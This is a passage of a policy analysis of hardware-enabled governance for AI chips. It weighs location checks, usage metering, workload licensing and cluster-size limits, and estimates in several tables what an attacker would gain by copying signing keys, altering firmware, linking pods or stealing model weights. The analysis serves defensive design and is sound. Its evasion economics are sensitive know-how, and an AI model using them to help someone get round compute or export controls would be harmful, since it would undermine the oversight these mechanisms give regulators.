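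Developers also have ordinary reasons to improve decentralised training methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that these methods will help large cloud companies that want to link several sites, as well as communities training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, which would let a company draw on several local power supplies, but predicts that developers will build bigger single data centres first. Anyone trying to get round a cluster-size limit could use the techniques developed for such projects.

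Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about chips with guarantee processors. They think such chips could probably detect and prevent their own use in distributed training. They also think training across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible. Covenant-72B is consistent with these views, because its participants used data-centre chips without guarantee processors. But detecting distributed training depends on identifying the kind of work the chips are doing, so an owner could try to disguise that work, as with metering and approved-work licences.

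### Uses that the limit never touched

A cluster-size limit doesn't prevent work that fits inside a pod. The owner in the example could still run 50,000 agents, and the government that reads messages from 100 million people could do so with 3 to 12 separate pods. An owner could also use a pod to fine-tune an open-weight model for a forbidden purpose. Defeating the limit therefore gains an attacker almost nothing for these uses.

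Under the limit, the owner could still run about 126 experiments a year, each using 10^24 FLOP, by running one at a time on each pod. However, each experiment would take about 113 days, instead of three days on all 10,000 chips. This would greatly slow researchers who need one result before planning the next experiment. Defeating the limit would speed up their work, even though the total amount of computing would stay the same.

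The limit's effect on reinforcement learning depends on how slow the links are, because pods that generate attempts at tasks need the latest weights regularly. A one-terabyte model takes 17 minutes to send at 1 GB a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The strict limit would also hinder legitimate work with images and video, which use far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing some pods to do this work under closer supervision.

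They also warn that developers may come to spend most of their training compute on inference that creates high-quality data for the next model. Separate pods could generate this data and send the text over slow links, leaving much less work for the chips that update the weights. If that remaining work fitted inside one pod, the owner could train the model without defeating the limit.

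## Deciding how strongly to protect each function

The gains calculated so far are for an attacker who defeats one governance function at a time. On a real chip, the four functions would probably share a root of trust, firmware and keys, so one successful attack could defeat several of them.

### One break, several functions

Ansari describes proposals that would build location checks, workload reports and licences on the H100's existing keys, firmware checks and attestations. Reusing these parts saves the designer money but can also make attacks cheaper. The table shows what an attacker would gain by defeating each part. Its entries are inferred from how the functions work, and assume that firmware enforces the licence and that no inspections back up the chip's controls.

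| What the attacker obtains | Location verification | Usage metering | Workload licensing | Cluster-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a chip's signing key | Defeated | Defeated | Still works | Weakened, because another device can pose as the chip |
| Control of a chip's firmware | Still works if the key stays secret | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
| The licence authority's key | Still works | Still works | Defeated on every chip | Still works, unless the same key sets the cap |

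An attacker who copies a chip's signing key can produce false reports from any computer, but can't make a chip accept an expired licence, because the chip checks licences against the authority's public key. An attacker who alters the firmware can make the chip ignore a licence or miscount its work. The chip's signed reply still has to travel from the chip, though, so its timing limits how far away the chip can be.

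This separation disappears if the authority renews licences only for chips that attest to their location and past use. Someone with a copied signing key could then submit false attestations and receive genuine licences. Linking the functions makes the rules harder to evade for an owner who hasn't broken any of the chip's protections, but it also makes the signing key much more useful to an attacker.

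A break can also spread to other devices. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a network design in which each device encrypts everything it sends with one key and shares that key with every device approved to receive the data. An attacker who compromised one device could therefore read or imitate the traffic of every device that sends to it. Each message also carries a record of the operations that contributed to it, so that an owner can't hide a large run by dividing it among many chips. A compromised device could presumably pass on data with a false record, which would defeat both the cluster-size limit and the meter.

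Ansari judges that well-resourced groups with physical access to a chip could already attack small signing circuits using commercially available equipment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, considers secrecy of the keys only part of the difficulty. Its *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies hardware auditability, meaning whether outsiders can check what a chip contains, as the biggest problem with trusted execution environments (TEEs). A state that can't inspect a rival's root of trust has reason to doubt every function that relies on it, even if nobody has attacked the chip.

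### A diverted chip with two locks

Suppose smugglers have taken the 10,000 chips in the running example to a country whose authorities won't seize them. Each chip has one lock that responds to a failed location check and another that responds to a missing licence. A strict lock of either kind stops the chip completely. A mild location lock slows the links between chips, which cuts the value of their work by 40 per cent. A mild licence lock slows each chip to 20 per cent of its normal speed. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that these two effects multiply.

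| Functions defeated | Yearly value with strict locks | Gain | Yearly value with mild locks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | None | $21 million | None |
| Location verification only | $0 | $0 | $35 million | $14 million |
| Licensing only | $0 | $0 | $105 million | $84 million |
| Both | $175 million | $175 million | $175 million | $154 million |

With strict locks, an attacker gains nothing by defeating either function alone but gains $175 million by defeating both. With mild locks, the attacker gains $154 million by defeating both, while the separate gains add up to only $98 million. A designer who considered each function alone would underestimate what an attacker would pay to defeat both.

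The second lock improves security only if the attacker has to pay separately to defeat it. If each lock costs $10,000 per chip to defeat and the locks share no parts, defeating both costs $200 million, which is more than the chips can earn in a year. If both locks rely on the same firmware, the second adds nothing to the cost of the attack, because a single attack at $10,000 per chip defeats both. The attacker then spends $100 million and makes a profit of $75 million.

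The gains from defeating different functions can also overlap. If a false meter reading already hides a forbidden training run, a false location that hides the same run adds little to the attacker's gain.

### The case for a single enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose the design in which governance functions share the most components, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and one guarantee processor, which can check the chip's location, count its operations, require a licence and control which other devices receive its data. If sensors detect an intrusion, they wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. In an optional version, they also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors work independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

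Ansari's comparison of the metering designs applies to all four functions. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who gets through the enclosure undetected may reach everything inside.

Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out, and any opening for the air or liquid is a possible weakness.

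An enclosure could hold one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But each one protects more value and needs repairs more often. The table uses the running example's rent of $2 per chip-hour and Meta's failure rate of about one per 50,000 chip-hours.

| Chips in one enclosure | Value of a year's work | Average time between failures |
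|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,500 | 5.7 years |
| 8 | $140,000 | 8.6 months |
| 72 | $1.3 million | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | $175 million | 5 hours |

NVIDIA sells racks of 72 chips. At Meta's failure rate, a sealed rack of that size would have about 38 failures in three years. Some of these might not require opening the rack, and the designers could include spare chips, but 38 failures would still be a lot for a rack that is meant to stay sealed.

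The enclosure also has to be affordable. As a rough guess, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts the acceptable increase in cost at 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. For a $30,000 chip, those increases are $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively.

A design can also use fewer shared components. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. A backdoor planted by one bloc would then be much less useful. However, the circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, or several nested enclosures. They think that doubling the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost would not rule out the idea.

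### Protection for one function alone

Strengthening the signing key, the firmware check or the enclosure helps every function that uses it. Other parts mostly serve one function, and a designer can strengthen them separately:

- For location verification, these are the landmark servers and the assumptions about how fast signals travel.
- For metering, they are separate electricity meters and the regulator's own copies of the chips' reports.
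- For licensing, they are the authority's signing keys and the circuits that stop an unlicensed chip.
- For a cluster-size limit, they are the encryption on the links between chips and the network equipment.

The choice of functions matters because some of them require costly encryption. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fastest links would take roughly 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, which would cost the owner in the example about $5 million a year. A chip that only had to report its location would not need this encryption.

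Savings like this are one argument for narrow mechanisms. *New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* suggests that narrow mechanisms might be technically easier and more desirable than flexible ones. A device that could only answer location checks would not need access to the owner's data or the ability to stop the chip, so attackers would have less to exploit and foreign buyers would have less reason to worry about it.

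A narrow device could also be obsolete before it became widespread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when manufacturers start work on them. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between about September 2030 and November 2034. Inference has become much more important for AI research within a single year, so it would be risky to build a chip that could only ever enforce today's rules on training.

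Ansari quotes Lennart Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who warn that "intrusive compute governance measures risk infringing on civil liberties". They also warn that centralised control could entrench existing inequalities of power. These are reasons to leave out a lock that a policy doesn't need, even if adding it would be cheap.

Heim and colleagues also point to existing tools. They rate it highly feasible for cloud companies to suspend or limit a customer, but consider detailed checks on workloads currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. Where a regulator can rely on the cloud company, the chip itself may need little extra protection. The regulator can't do so when owners run their own chips or when the cloud company is itself the suspect.

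### How capable the attacker is

Ansari sets two standards of protection for his three tiers of attacker. Protection against commercial companies and well-resourced non-state groups has to make evasion cost more than compliance, while protection against states has to make tampering detectable.

The standard against states follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material. Ansari argues that inspections, close examination of sample chips, or inconsistencies in a registry could similarly expose a state that attacked its own chips.

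Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states, because deterrence doesn't work on everyone. A terrorist organisation may be indifferent to punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it. Only a chip that itself enforces the rule would constrain such actors. O'Gara and colleagues likewise think that governance hardware will need protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

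This is a good argument that such protection would be valuable, but not that anyone can build it yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, from the same project, accepts that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures. Petrie and colleagues also say that early versions may have to accept weaker security.

The sources disagree about whether a state could repeat a physical attack on thousands of chips. Ansari considers this economically implausible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scenario in which a state that has openly broken a treaty employs thousands of experts and sets up a systematic process for disabling the protection. It also says the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

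For a rough calculation, suppose the only cost is specialists' time, at $200,000 a year each. The government in the licensing example, which values forbidden work at $10 per chip-hour, gains $74,500 from each altered chip, so it would break even if each chip took a specialist about four and a half months. If each took a week, 200 specialists could alter all 10,000 chips in about a year for $40 million. Ansari's claim is therefore plausible if each chip takes months of work or failed attempts destroy many chips, but doubtful if the work becomes routine.

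Even a strong enclosure offers little protection against a flaw planted during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie's remedies include assigning chips to customers at random, so that an attacker can't arrange to buy a whole compromised batch. If 1,000 chips in a million were compromised, an owner who received 10,000 at random would get about ten compromised ones. Ten would be too few to evade a licence on the whole cluster, but might be enough to steal a model.

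### When evidence of tampering is enough

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what chips have done. A guarantee about their future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rule, because inspections don't deter an owner who breaks the rules openly.

Tamper evidence depends on a registry, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can check it for damage. Aarne and Petrie say a system could do without a registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and had no competition from ungoverned chips. They consider this very unlikely when governments first start relying on such devices. They also propose that chips record when they were switched off, since an owner might tamper with them then, and that failed devices be sent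 to a trusted facility for destruction.

Random inspections are more likely to catch an owner who has altered many chips than one who has altered a few. Suppose inspectors examine 100 of an owner's 10,000 chips and always recognise tampering. They would almost certainly catch an owner who had altered the meters on 9,000 chips. They would have a 33 per cent chance of catching one who had altered 40 chips to link separate pods, and a 1 per cent chance of catching one who had altered a single chip to steal a model. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding any of the 40, they would have to examine about 720 chips.

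The timing of inspections matters too. An unlicensed chip earns its owner money every hour it runs, so an inspection halfway through the year prevents half the loss. A training run, however, may yield most of its value only at the end. Inspectors who came every six months would interrupt the example's 289-day run of 10^26 FLOP, but an owner with 100,000 chips could start and finish the same run between two visits. Even if inspectors later found evidence of the run, the owner might already have sent the model elsewhere.

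If an attacker's gain cannot be reversed, as when a model is stolen, the enclosure has to destroy the secrets before the attacker reaches them.

Deriving the secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure is a compromise between evidence and prevention. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the device can no longer recreate its key. This method needs no battery. It suits reporting functions because a chip without its key can't sign a false report. It is weaker for licensing because the chip may still compute without the key. A designer could encrypt the firmware so that the chip needed the key to run, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy to unlock every device. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

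Chips that disable themselves also create a risk for honest owners. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, an owner with 10,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, would lose about $300,000 worth of chips a year. If one in 100 did, the loss would be $3 million, not counting interrupted work.

The FlexHEG proposal's research plan starts with tamper evidence. It allows two to ten person-years to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data-centre chips, with results usable within one to three years. It gives tamper resistance a lower priority because companies will probably develop it anyway to protect their models.

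*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this approach to the Biological Weapons Convention, which it says discourages violations despite imperfect verification. The convention is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while party to it. Evidence of tampering deters a state only if someone is likely to find it and the consequences outweigh what the state hopes to gain.

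### The order under three aims

The next table ranks the functions by the minimum cost per altered chip that would deter the cheapest attack on the chips themselves. It uses the running example's figures and leaves out penalties, development costs and attacks on central keys or landmark servers. For the third aim, an agreement limits all work, including inference, to half the chips' capacity. Evading that limit is worth $88 million a year at market prices.

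| Function | Keeping chips out of a country | Capping the largest training run | Verifying an agreement that also covers inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Second: $8,800 | Last: nothing to gain in a permitted country | Last: little to gain unless the meter also fails |
| Usage metering | Joint last: little effect on where chips go | Second: $17,900 | First: $17,500 |
| Workload licensing | First: $17,300 | Third: $16,100 | Second: $8,800 |
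| Cluster-size limit | Joint last: little effect on where chips go | First: $4.0 million | Third: $880 at most |

The cluster-size limit changes rank the most. It ranks first when the goal is to cap a training run, because an attacker could link the pods by altering only 40 chips. It drops to third once the agreement covers inference, because separate copies of a model don't need fast links to each other. This drop depends on the assumption that the most valuable forbidden work needs thousands of chips to act as one machine.

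Low-communication training weakens that assumption even for pretraining. If it needed 20 per cent more computing than ordinary training, the gain from defeating the cluster-size limit would fall from $4.0 million per altered chip to $700,000. The limit would still rank first by gain per altered chip, and would fall below metering only if the extra computing were less than about 0.5 per cent, or $0.7 million for the whole run. By total gain, however, metering would rank well above the limit at 20 per cent extra computing, with $161 million against $28 million.

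Metering comes ahead of licensing in the third column because the owner can gain the same amount of work by altering fewer chips. To stay under a limit on the cluster's total work, the owner could make 5,000 chips look idle while they ran at full speed. If a licence gave each chip its own half-sized allowance, the owner would have to alter all 10,000 for the same gain. The order reverses if the licensing system also keeps secret models on governed chips, because stealing a $300 million model might take only one to nine devices. That raises the minimum cost to between $33 million and $300 million per device. If the models' weights are already public, there is nothing to steal and metering stays first.

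If the goal is to keep chips out of a country, the order of the functions depends on what happens after a chip fails a location check. The table assumes that the regulator only receives a report and that the authorities can seize the chips. If the chip stops working instead, faking its location is worth up to $17,500 to an attacker, about the same as defeating a licence.

A higher price per hour of computing raises most of the figures but doesn't change their order. The order can change if a state values one use far more than the others. For instance, if a government wants a military model but has little interest in selling inference, the market figures understate its reason to attack the cluster-size limit.

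A high place in the table doesn't mean that stronger chips are the answer. Suppose a better enclosure doubles the cost of altering a chip from $10,000 to $20,000:

| Attack | Gain | Cost at $10,000 per chip | Cost at $20,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying every chip's key to fake its location | $88 million | $100 million, deterred | $200 million, deterred |
| Silencing 9,000 meters | $161 million | $90 million, pays | $180 million, deterred |
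| Defeating the licence on 10,000 chips | $173 million | $100 million, pays | $200 million, deterred |
| Linking pods through 40 chips | $161 million | $400,000, pays | $800,000, pays |
| Stealing a model through one chip | $300 million | $10,000, pays | $20,000, pays |

On these figures, the better enclosure changes the outcome only for metering and licensing. The location keys were already strong enough, and no plausible enclosure would deter the last two attacks. Money for cluster-size limits would be better spent on network equipment, cameras and gateways. To protect models, a designer would do better to divide the weights among devices and limit how much data can leave the building.

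Licensing may need even more protection than the table suggests, because its figure covers only one year of a chip's life.

### Does ranking matter if the hardware is shared?

If all four functions sit behind the same enclosure, they all get the same protection, whichever one the designer considers most important. It therefore seems that the designer should protect the enclosure against the most profitable attack and ignore how the functions rank.

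If location reports and FLOP counts are signed with the same key, a designer can't protect that key weakly for one and strongly for the other. Separate keys could limit the damage from a software leak, but an attacker who physically extracted the master secret from which the chip derives them would probably get both keys.

The designer's choice of functions affects how attractive the chip's enclosure is to attack. An owner beyond the authorities' reach gains almost nothing by breaking into a chip that only reports its location. If the chip also requires a licence, getting through the same enclosure is worth $17,300 to that owner. An owner who breaks in to unlock the chip may also be able to falsify its location, so adding the licence makes the location reports less secure. A cautious designer might therefore leave licensing out until the enclosure is strong enough to protect it.

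Ranking the functions also helps to allocate money for protections outside the enclosure. Better landmarks don't protect a licensing authority whose keys are exposed, and a vault for those keys doesn't stop an owner from linking pods. Inspectors have to decide where to focus too, and they need to examine far more chips to find 40 bridges than to find thousands of altered meters.

Protection can also vary by destination. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a lower limit on certain exports of ordinary chips to less trusted countries and suspected smuggling hubs. Exporters could still ship up to the original limit of 1,700 if the chips above the lower limit had a "High Security" certificate from BIS and other US agencies. At the running example's prices, 1,700 chips do about $30 million worth of work a year, which gives buyers a reason to accept the more secure version. The certificate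 would achieve less if smugglers could easily get uncertified chips elsewhere, because they would have little reason to attack the secure ones.
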